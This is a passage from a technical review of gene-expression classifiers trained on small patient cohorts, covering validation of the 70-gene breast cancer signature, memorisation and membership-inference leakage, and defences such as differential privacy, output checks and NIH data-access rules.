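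In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment on the reanalysis, Ioannidis (2005) described another cause of excessive optimism. With data on one gene in 200 patients, half of whom had died, a researcher could try different cut-offs, subgroups and follow-up times until the gene seemed to affect survival. Ioannidis called for validation by completely independent teams and for studies with several thousand patients in total, about a hundred times the usual number.

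The selected genes also depended heavily on which patients were in the sample. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007), in *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, describe resampling the data behind the 70-gene signature, a well-known test for the risk that breast cancer will spread. They drew 78 of the 97 patients at random 500 times and selected the top 50 genes each time. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared in more than half of the lists, and 564 different genes appeared at least once. Many genes have nearly the same correlation with the outcome, so replacing a few patients is enough to change their ranking.

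Some selected genes will have no real connection to the disease. Michiels and colleagues cite a calculation with 20,000 genes, of which 200 truly differ between two groups. With five patients per group, 182 of the top 200 genes would be false positives. Reducing the share of false positives to 5% would require 56 patients per group.

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) estimated in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their gene lists to typically share half their genes.

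Classifiers that use different genes can still make similar predictions. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples from eight datasets. Gene lists from separate groups of 600 samples shared an average of 17% of their genes, but with 300 samples the classifiers agreed on up to 95% of predicted outcomes. Fan, Oh and Perou (2006) applied five expression models that shared few genes to the same 295 patients, and most of the models largely agreed with one another. An unstable gene list is therefore a reason to doubt claims about which genes drive a disease, but it is weaker evidence that the predictions are wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right, since two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

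### The 70-gene breast cancer test

The 70-gene signature shows that a classifier built from a small cohort can be useful. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues built the signature from the tumours of 78 women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Within five years, 34 of the women developed distant metastases. The researchers chose the 70 genes most strongly correlated with this outcome and classified each tumour by its similarity to an average profile.

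The first results were too optimistic, partly because the researchers compared the signature with clinical measures on the same 78 women they had used to build it. The slides *Cross-validation and the Bootstrap* describe a fairer comparison, which uses predictions for each woman from a classifier built without her data. After adjustment for six clinical measures, a high-risk result multiplied the odds of a poor outcome by about 60 with the original predictions and by about 4.7 with the fairer ones, so the signature was still informative.

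A later study of 295 patients included 61 women from the original work, some of whom had helped to train the classifier. Michiels and colleagues recalculated the results for the 180 patients who were new and whose five-year outcome was known, and compared them with another study of 307 patients:

| New patients | Relapses classified as high risk | Non-relapses classified as low risk |
|---|---|---|
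| 180 | 93% (81–99%) | 53% (44–61%) |
| 307 | 90% (78–95%) | 42% (36–48%) |

Suppose 20 of 100 women will relapse. With the figures from the larger group, the test would classify about 64 women as high risk, of whom 18 would relapse, and 36 as low risk, of whom two would relapse. The test is thus much better at finding women who will probably do well than at predicting who will relapse.

It was less clear whether the test added much to what doctors already knew. In 234 patients from the larger follow-up who had not been in the first study, adding the signature to age, tumour grade and other standard factors improved predictions moderately, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

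The MINDACT trial then tested the signature in practice, with 6,693 women with early breast cancer. Doctors estimated each woman's risk twice, once from clinical features and once from the 70 genes. If the two estimates differed, one was randomly chosen and used to decide whether she received chemotherapy. Cardoso and colleagues reported in 2016 that among women with high clinical but low genomic risk who did not receive chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive without distant metastases after five years. This was 1.5 percentage points lower than among similar women who received it.

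A signature from 78 patients therefore helped identify women who could reasonably consider avoiding chemotherapy. This is consistent with the reanalyses, because a rough division into higher and lower risk can remain valid in new patients even if the choice of genes is partly arbitrary, particularly if many genes reflect the same process. Michiels and colleagues note that several breast cancer signatures are closely related to tumour grade, which pathologists already assess under the microscope. One success does not show how often small cohorts produce useful classifiers, because failed classifiers rarely reach a large trial.

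### What counts as external validation

External validation means testing a finished classifier on patients whose data were not used to build it. Michiels and colleagues recommend that the first such test use the same kind of patients and the same outcome as the original study. The genes, measurement method, equation and cut-off between high and low risk must also stay the same. One supposed validation of the 70-gene signature, in 96 patients, tested a different classifier, because it used only 60 of the genes, a different measuring technique, a new equation and a new cut-off.

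When researchers use the validation patients' outcomes to choose a new cut-off, those patients become training patients. If another laboratory's measurements require a new cut-off, they can set it using one group of local patients and test it on another.

The same standards apply to models pre-trained on other people's expression profiles, which might let a small cohort benefit from larger ones. Pre-training can make an image classifier accurate with only a few training images per class, as in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments. It is not yet known whether pre-trained expression models help small cohorts in a similar way.

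A fair test would give a pre-trained model and a simple regularised classifier the same small cohort, then compare them on patients from another hospital. The researchers would also need to check that the second hospital's data were not used in pre-training. Such overlap is a particular risk with public collections such as TCGA, which are an obvious source of pre-training profiles.

### Perfect fit, poor accuracy and leakage

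A model trained on a small cohort can easily fit its training labels perfectly, perform poorly on new patients and reveal who was in the training set. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A classifier that predicts sex from XIST, a gene normally active only in cells with two X chromosomes, could fit every training label and still be right about nearly all new patients. If it reported only the predicted sex, leaving one patient out of training would almost never change that patient's result, so a membership attack would have little to detect. In benign overfitting, by contrast, a classifier that fits its training data perfectly is also accurate on new patients but can still expose the patients it was trained on.

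A classifier can be inaccurate without overfitting or revealing which patients it was trained on. A model that classified every TCGA breast tumour as luminal A would be wrong about 48% of them, whether or not they were in its training set. Because it gives every tumour the same label, its outputs can't show which patients were in that set.

Leakage can be severe in an accurate model that does not fit its training labels exactly. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared several types of model on the emergency department records from their privacy audit. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.834 for outcomes such as admission to hospital, compared with 0.825 for logistic regression. But including a patient's records in training detectably changed the random forest's predictions for 93.5% of training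 records, compared with 0.8% for logistic regression. Each final group in the forest's trees had to contain at least four records, which generally prevents an exact fit.

These percentages come from comparing 100 models trained with each patient to 100 trained without that patient. They include changes far too small for an attacker with a single model to exploit. Still, the contrast shows that two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they memorise.

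### When a training patient comes back

Memorisation can also affect the care of patients who contributed training data. Suppose a model is trained on three normal heart tracings from one person, who later has a heart attack. The new tracing resembles the old ones in ways peculiar to that person, so the model may underestimate the probability of a heart attack. Knolle and colleagues call this shift in later predictions towards the patient's earlier state of health memorisation bias.

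They looked for it in two collections of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency records. They split each returning patient's records by date and trained only on the earlier ones. As in their earlier audit, they trained each model on a random half of the patients, but this time they compared predictions for a patient's later records between models that had seen that patient's earlier records and models that had not. When they instead assigned the models to the two groups at random, they found no significant difference for any record.

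Most shifts were small, but a few exceeded 70 percentage points. In the emergency records, the random forest's predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later records, by up to 16.7 points. For logistic regression, the figures were 0.04% and 1.2 points. The bias became rarer and weaker with time, but in the largest collection, which held electrocardiograms from 1.8 million people, it sometimes persisted for more than 25 years.

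Models trained on a patient's earlier records were more accurate than models trained without those records if the patient's health was unchanged, but they more often missed conditions that were absent from those records. A hospital that tests a model mostly on returning patients in stable health could therefore overestimate its accuracy and overlook its tendency to miss new conditions.

The number of additional missed diagnoses was modest. Knolle and colleagues calculated the diagnostic effects only for later records with a significant change, and they split the data in a way that raised the share of new conditions. Their simulation also included no doctors to correct the models. The experiments are good evidence that the bias exists, but they do not show how often it would harm patients in practice.

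No one has measured this bias in a gene-expression classifier, but the minimum-norm fit shows how it could arise. In the earlier example with 40 patients, 20,000 independent genes and random labels, the weights contain a copy of each patient's profile. If a training patient gave a new sample whose profile correlated at 0.3 with the old one, that copy would push the output about 0.3 towards the old label. Chance similarities to the other patients would contribute only about 0.04 in either direction, so the patient would almost certainly receive the old label.

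Genotypes could produce an even stronger bias because they barely change. If a model fits its training labels exactly and a patient's genotype is measured again without error, the model will return the patient's training label, even if the patient has become ill since.

### What causes a fall in accuracy

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100% of its training patients, 80% of left-out patients from the same hospital and 70% of patients elsewhere. If the researchers cross-validated correctly, the 20-point difference between training and left-out patients is roughly the average memorisation score.

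The other 10 points could have several causes. The second hospital may treat sicker patients, define the disease differently or use other laboratory equipment. The classifier may also have learned a peculiarity of the first hospital that all its training patients shared. That would not count as memorisation of a record, because leaving out any one patient would hardly change the pattern. With only 40 patients in each test, the whole difference could easily be due to chance.

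Flawed cross-validation makes these causes harder to separate. If the researchers had chosen the genes using every patient's label, they might have estimated an accuracy of 97% instead of 80%. Most of the fall to 70% would then seem to come from moving to another hospital, although the classifier was never 97% accurate on new patients at the first hospital.

A hospital also cannot measure memorisation bias by comparing a classifier's error rates for returning and first-time patients. Returning patients may be older or have more illnesses, which can make them harder or easier to diagnose whether or not the classifier was trained on their data. To attribute a difference to memorisation, the hospital would need to compare predictions for the same records from comparable models trained with and without the patient's earlier data. A single missed diagnosis requires the same comparison, because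 a model trained without the patient's data might have missed it too.

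## Reducing memorisation and deciding whether to release a model

Developers can reduce memorisation by changing the training data, the training procedure or the outputs that users see. Most of these measures weaken the attacks tried so far but do not limit what a better attack could do. Differential privacy does set such a limit, but the noise it requires reduces accuracy most when there are few patients and many genes.

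### Larger classes and fewer genes

Recruiting more patients with a given label reduces each patient's influence on what the model learns about that label. If recruitment is impossible, merging two similar subtypes can have a similar effect. In the centroid model with 200 effective features, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% detects about 80% of members in a class of 20 and 23% in a class of 80. Merging a subtype of 20 patients with one of 60 would therefore protect the smaller group considerably, but the model could no longer distinguish the two subtypes, which doctors may need it to do.

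A small subtype has to be merged with others before training. If a service trains on separate subtypes and combines them only in its answers, the model's weights still depend on the small subtype.

Using fewer genes leaves less individual variation for an attacker to recognise. Suppose an ordinary least-squares model is fitted to 200 patients, using genes chosen in advance. By Dorseuil and colleagues' leverage formula, if the model uses 50 genes, a patient with average leverage has a squared training error that is 56% of the squared error when that patient is left out of the fit. With 150 genes, it is only 6%. The loss of accuracy from using fewer genes depends on how much the omitted genes would have improved the predictions.

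### Leakage through gene selection

A short gene list protects patients much less if researchers choose it using those patients' labels. Suppose a team has 200 patients, half with each of two labels, and 20,000 independent genes that are all unrelated to the label. The team publishes the 100 genes most strongly correlated with the label and states which group each gene is more active in.

By chance alone, these 100 genes have an average absolute correlation of about 0.22 with the labels. That correlation comes from the training patients, so their readings tend to agree with the published directions. An attacker who knows someone's profile and label can add up the person's standardised readings on the 100 genes, reversing the sign of those whose published direction for that label is downwards. The total averages 0 for non-members and about 22 for members, with a standard deviation of about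 10 for both. At a false positive rate of 1%, this attack detects about 45% of members.

If the team had taken the same number of genes from an earlier study and published only their directions in its own data, the attack would detect about 4%. Real panels should leak less than the first figure suggests, because genes are correlated and some truly differ between the groups. A list without directions or weights would also be almost useless for this attack, but a usable classifier has to include them.

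Other preparation steps can also leak information about the training cohort. Many classifiers standardise a new patient's readings using the cohort's average for each gene, so the model file contains those averages. Like class centroids, they can reveal who was in the cohort. Taking the averages from a public dataset avoids this, if the laboratories' measurements are comparable.

### Sparsity and early stopping

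Sparsity barely weakened the attack in Chen and colleagues' yeast experiment. A Lasso also selects genes using the private labels, so its gene list can leak private information, as can any other list selected that way.

Early stopping reduces memorisation because gradient descent fits strong patterns first. In the earlier example with 20,000 genes, two hidden factors account for half the variance and noise specific to each gene accounts for the rest. With 200 patients, training has fitted only about 3% of the remainder of the labels when it has fitted 95% of the part that follows the two factors. With 40 patients, the figure rises from 3% to about 13%, because the factors stand out less from the noise.

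Early stopping removes little useful signal if the disease affects the strong patterns. If the disease affects only a few genes that vary little, early stopping removes the useful signal along with the individual variation. Tan and colleagues found a good trade-off in their neural networks, but neither their results nor this calculation establishes a limit on what an attacker could learn.

### Frozen pre-trained representations

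A pre-trained encoder is a network that has learned from other people's data to turn a long profile into a shorter list of numbers. A developer can freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small final classifier on the private patient data. If the encoder produces 100 numbers per patient, a two-class classifier has about 100 weights instead of 20,000.

Freezing the encoder only partly protects patients in the private data. Tobaben and colleagues' image classifiers all used pre-trained networks, and the attack still detected many members of small classes.

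Developers also have to avoid adapting the encoder to the private data. Niinimäki and colleagues reshaped TCGA data to match the distribution of a private dataset, then trained an encoder on the result. In *Differential Private Deep Learning Models for Analyzing Breast Cancer Omics Data*, Islam, Mohammed and colleagues (2022) call this reshaping a privacy violation, because someone could study the reshaped public data to learn about the private records.

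In distillation, a "teacher" model trained on private records labels a public dataset, and the developer releases a "student" model trained only on that labelled dataset. Kehl, Jee and colleagues tried this with doctors' notes in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* (2024). Their student models identified cancer, its progression and its response to treatment with AUCs above 0.90, even at a second cancer centre.

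They also attacked a deliberately overfitted teacher and its student. The attack had an AUC of 0.71 against the teacher and 0.55 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.66) against the student. However, this student had failed to learn and gave nearly the same output for every note, so its low leakage is not evidence that a useful student would be safe.

Distilling a gene classifier could pass information about its training patients to the student model. If a linear teacher reports exact scores for 20,000 linearly independent public profiles, the student can recover every weight, including what each private patient contributed to it. Kehl and colleagues suggest a version with stronger protection, in which several teachers learn from separate groups of patients and the developer adds noise to their combined labels. With 200 patients and ten teachers, each teacher would learn from only 20 patients.

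### Why federated training does not protect the finished model

Federated training lets hospitals build a model together without exchanging records. Each hospital calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its own patients, and a coordinator combines these updates. This can increase the number of patients per class, which helps reduce memorisation, but Kehl and colleagues point out that the updates come from private data.

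In the simplest version, each hospital sends the sum of its patients' gradients at every step. A patient's gradient measures how their loss changes with each weight. The hospitals' sums add up to the total for all patients, so the finished model is the same as if the hospitals had pooled their records. An attack on the finished model therefore works equally well in both cases.

The updates can reveal more than the finished model. For a linear classifier, one patient's gradient is the patient's profile multiplied by a single number, so an update based on one patient reveals the whole profile up to scale. Encryption can hide the separate updates and reveal only their total, but it does not change the finished model.

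### Coarser outputs

Reporting only the predicted category hides the confidence scores that LiRA and RMIA use, but it also hides a measure of uncertainty that can matter for treatment. It doesn't stop every attack, since Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, cite membership attacks that need only the predicted labels.

An attacker can recover a linear classifier's weights even if the service reports only categories. The attacker starts with a profile near the boundary between categories and changes one gene's reading until the category flips. The larger the gene's weight, the smaller the change needed. About ten queries per gene, or 200,000 for 20,000 genes, would give good estimates of the weights' relative sizes. The service therefore needs to limit queries and reject implausible profiles.

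Explanations give an attacker more information. Lucieri and colleagues tested this on models for skin and eye images. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, explanations based on clinical concepts increased vulnerability by up to 16% compared with explanations that marked important pixels. In more realistic attacks, explanations made a negligible difference.

Linear gene classifiers are even easier to copy. If a service reports how much each gene contributed to a score, an attacker can divide each contribution by the reading they submitted for that gene and obtain all the weights from a single query.

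### The limit that differential privacy sets

The limit on attacks follows from the definition of differential privacy. Consider all the possible models that would lead an attacker to call a particular patient a member. Training with the patient's record produces one of these models with a probability at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The first probability is the attack's TPR and the second is its FPR, so

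TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the same definition to the models that would lead the attacker to answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which is the lower of the two when ε is large. With a negligible δ, the limits at an FPR of 1% are:

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

If an attacker initially estimates a 1% chance that someone is in the training set, a positive result can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε = 1 and at most 36% when ε = 4.

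The guarantee usually covers one record. If a patient contributed three samples, ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 3 for the patient, and the limit on the TPR rises from 2.7% to about 20%. The developer can avoid this by treating all of a patient's samples as one unit during training.

Lucieri and colleagues found that differential privacy failed to stop attacks on medical image models in some unfavourable settings, and sometimes made the models more vulnerable. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits how well an attack can do. A private model can stay within that limit and still leak more than a non-private model that leaks very little.

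### Private gradient descent

Developers usually obtain the guarantee by modifying gradient descent, following a method from Abadi and colleagues that Islam and colleagues also used. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of patients.
2. Calculate the gradient for each patient separately.
3. If a gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to C. This limit is the clipping norm.
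4. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and use the result to adjust the weights.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen limit.

Clipping prevents any patient from shifting the sum by more than C, and the noise makes shifts of that size hard to detect. If a single step uses 100 patients and σ = 1, including one more patient moves the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise. Even an attacker who sees the noisy sum and knows everyone else's records can detect at most 9% of members at an FPR of 1%.

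For the same step, the standard calculation gives an ε of about 4.4 when δ is 0.00001. With these values, the formula gives a limit of 80%, which is true but very loose. Developers should therefore report the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps along with ε, so others can calculate the tighter limit.

The number of weights matters because every weight receives its own noise. For p weights, the noise has a total length of about σC√p. With σ = 1, this is about 141C for 20,000 weights but only 10C for 100 weights. The sum of 100 clipped gradients has a length of at most 100C, which it can reach only if they all point in the same direction.

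Adding noise can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose 200 of 20,000 independent genes differ between two equally common subtypes by one standard deviation, and the other genes carry no signal. Without noise, a linear classifier built in one step from 100 clipped gradients would classify about 99.9% of new patients correctly. With σ = 1, it would classify about 60% correctly. If an earlier study had identified the 200 genes and the team trained on those alone, the classifier would be right over 99.9% of the time even with this noise.

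Taking more steps doesn't solve the problem. If each step uses all the patients, 100 similar steps multiply the signal by 100 and the accumulated noise by 10. But keeping the same guarantee requires 10 times as much noise in each step, which cancels the gain. Adding patients does help, because the signal grows with their number while the noise needed to hide one patient stays the same.

### Private training on genomic data

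Islam and colleagues ran an early test of whether a private encoder can reduce these drawbacks. They trained an autoencoder with differential privacy to compress each profile to 2,000 numbers, then trained private models on those numbers.

One model predicted whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects treatment. It used the number of copies of about 18,000 genes in each tumour, and was trained on 991 patients and tested on 984. The best result was 76% accuracy and an AUC of 0.78, at ε = 20. Among the training patients, 80% had receptor-positive tumours, so always predicting "positive" would be more accurate if the test patients had a similar mix. The AUC shows that the model learned something, but ε = 20 provides practically no privacy guarantee.

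The drug experiments used gene expression and a much stricter setting, ε = 1. For each of 265 drugs, the models predicted how sensitive cancer cells grown in a laboratory would be, using about 350 to 850 cell lines. The results are average rank correlations between predicted and measured sensitivity, where 1 would be perfect:

| Input to the drug model | Private | Not private |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression without an encoder (earlier study by Honkela and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.26 |
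| Encoder trained on the breast cancer patients | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Encoder trained on TCGA | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The encoder seems to have reduced the loss in performance from privacy protection from 0.08 to 0.02, although the two studies also differed in other ways. Predictions were weak even without this protection.

The size of the autoencoder makes the small loss surprising. With 18,000 input genes, its layers would have about 370 million weights. At a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in one step would have a length of about 19,000C, while the summed gradients from all 991 breast cancer patients would have a length of at most 991C. The encoder may have mixed the genes largely at random, which can preserve much of the information in a profile. Comparing it with an untrained encoder of the same shape would show how much the private training contributed.

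The stated privacy budgets also need careful reading. When the same patients' records train both the encoder and the classifier, the privacy losses from the two stages add up. Islam and colleagues chose their model settings partly by testing them on private data, and argue that this was safe because the tests used the private encoder's output. But the encoder's privacy guarantee covers only the people whose records trained it, and passing other people's profiles through the encoder doesn't make those profiles private.

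Privacy protection can reduce a model's usefulness much more in smaller cohorts. The private autoencoder in Öztürk and colleagues' benchmark lost far more of its usefulness in the breast cohort than in the larger pooled one. Generating profiles is harder than predicting a label, but a cohort of 200 would have an even lower ratio of signal to noise.

### Controlled access and the NIH rules

Controlled access limits who can attack a model and adds penalties for trying. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires researchers who use its controlled-access genomic data to sign an agreement. Under its terms, they may not try to identify participants, and they need written permission to share the data or "data derivatives" with anyone outside the approved request. When the project closes, they must destroy both, but may keep encrypted copies of the minimum data needed for purposes such as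 verifying published results.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on controlled-access data, including their parameters, as data derivatives, so these rules apply to them. Approved users may still develop such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users and may not keep them after the project closes. NIH later described the restrictions as a temporary pause and asked for advice on how to protect the data. The restrictions apply until NIH issues further guidance.

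The notice does not mention classifiers. The agreement defines data derivatives broadly as data derived from controlled-access datasets, but its examples are datasets, such as genotypes filled in by statistical methods. A kernel machine that stores patients' profiles would plausibly count as a derivative. It is less clear whether a list of gene weights would, so a team that wants to publish one should ask NIH first.

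More expression data may soon come under access controls. In December 2025, NIH proposed requiring these controls for several kinds of human data from research it supports, including gene expression (NIH, 2025). Sharing such data openly would require either a legal basis or both participants' explicit consent and an institutional review. The consultation closed in March 2026.

The same proposal discusses offering a service without sharing the underlying data. An imputation server fills in missing genotypes by comparing a person's DNA with a reference panel. NIH asked whether approved users should be allowed to run such servers on controlled-access data if the servers protect the panel against known attacks, meet NIH security standards, and are federally funded or operated. A hosted classifier could work similarly, although the proposal covers only imputation.

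Restricting access does not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* reports that many research groups still hold participants' data exported before UK Biobank, a large British health study, moved to analysis on its own platform in 2024. Copies of a released model file would also remain in circulation, so a developer who is unsure about releasing a model can start with restricted access and widen it later.

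### Output checks in secure research environments

A secure research environment lets approved researchers analyse confidential data on a protected computer system, and staff check results before these leave the system. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* lists this check, called "safe outputs", as one of five safeguards, alongside controls on the people, projects, data and settings. HRA's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) says that the UK government's July 2026 guidance on access to human genomic data also builds on the same five safeguards.

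Staff have long-established checks for tables and regressions. The *SACRO technical deliverables report*, from a British project on partly automated output checking, describes a test that requires a regression to have more than a minimum number of residual degrees of freedom (the number of records minus the number of independently fitted weights). If this number is zero, the regression reproduces every training outcome, and anyone who has the model and a patient's other data can calculate that patient's outcome.

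A regression on 20,000 genes and 200 patients necessarily fails this test because the 200 linearly independent records use up all 200 degrees of freedom.

Passing the test of residual degrees of freedom is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, a model fitted to 978 genes in the 1,089 TCGA breast cancer patients has about 110 residual degrees of freedom, which would satisfy a minimum of 10, but an attacker who knows the outcomes could still detect many of the patients in its training data. The test can also miss gene selection. If researchers search 20,000 genes for the best 50 and then fit an ordinary regression on 200 patients, the final model has 149 residual degrees of freedom, which doesn't account for the search.

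The review *Disclosure control of machine learning models* found that existing rules for secure environments were unsatisfactory for more complicated models. Some organisations have developed their own procedures. HIC, which runs a secure environment in Dundee, may ask researchers to complete a form about their model at the start of a project, and often involves several teams in its review. HIC treats even a move between two projects inside its environment as both an export and an import of the model.

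Staff can test a model directly with SACRO-ML, a free toolkit from the same British research programme. It includes the LiRA attack, which the example on its PyPI page runs with 100 reference models.

### A classifier with 200 patients and 20,000 genes

The hospital in the earlier example has 200 patients, in subtypes of 120, 60 and 20, and 20,000 gene readings per patient. It should not release a minimum-norm fit to all the genes, because that model would fail the degrees-of-freedom test and expose the patients in its training set to anyone who knows their profiles and labels.

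A safer design would use about 50 genes from earlier studies and standardise new readings with averages from public data. An ordinary regression would then leave 149 residual degrees of freedom, with no hidden search of the training data to select genes. If doctors treat the two smaller subtypes the same way, the hospital can merge them into one class of 80 before training. The hospital should also use regularisation and cross-validate the whole procedure to measure how much these choices reduce accuracy.

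The hospital should then audit each patient's exposure in the model it plans to release. If the audit finds highly exposed patients, especially in the smallest subtype, the hospital can simplify the model further or restrict access. Even if it finds none, some risk remains in such a small cohort.

Differential privacy matters more if the hospital wants to publish the model file, since it cannot control what people do with the file afterwards. With one training step over all 200 patients, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 require a noise multiplier of about 3.7. If each patient's gradient is clipped to length C, the gradients add up to at most 200C, while the noise has a length of about 530C with 20,000 weights and 26C with 50. Private training is therefore realistic only for the small panel. Even there, the 20 patients in the smallest subtype contribute at most 20C, which is less than the noise, so the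 hospital needs to check accuracy for that subtype separately.

The acceptable risk depends on who could be in the cohort and who will receive the model. If everyone in the cohort has a stigmatised disease, the hospital has good reason to refuse a public release without a strong formal guarantee. Sharing the model with a partner hospital that has a contract and secure computers is less risky. If only the 20,000-gene model is accurate enough to be useful, the hospital can keep it on its own system, let approved doctors submit profiles, return only categories, and limit the number of queries.
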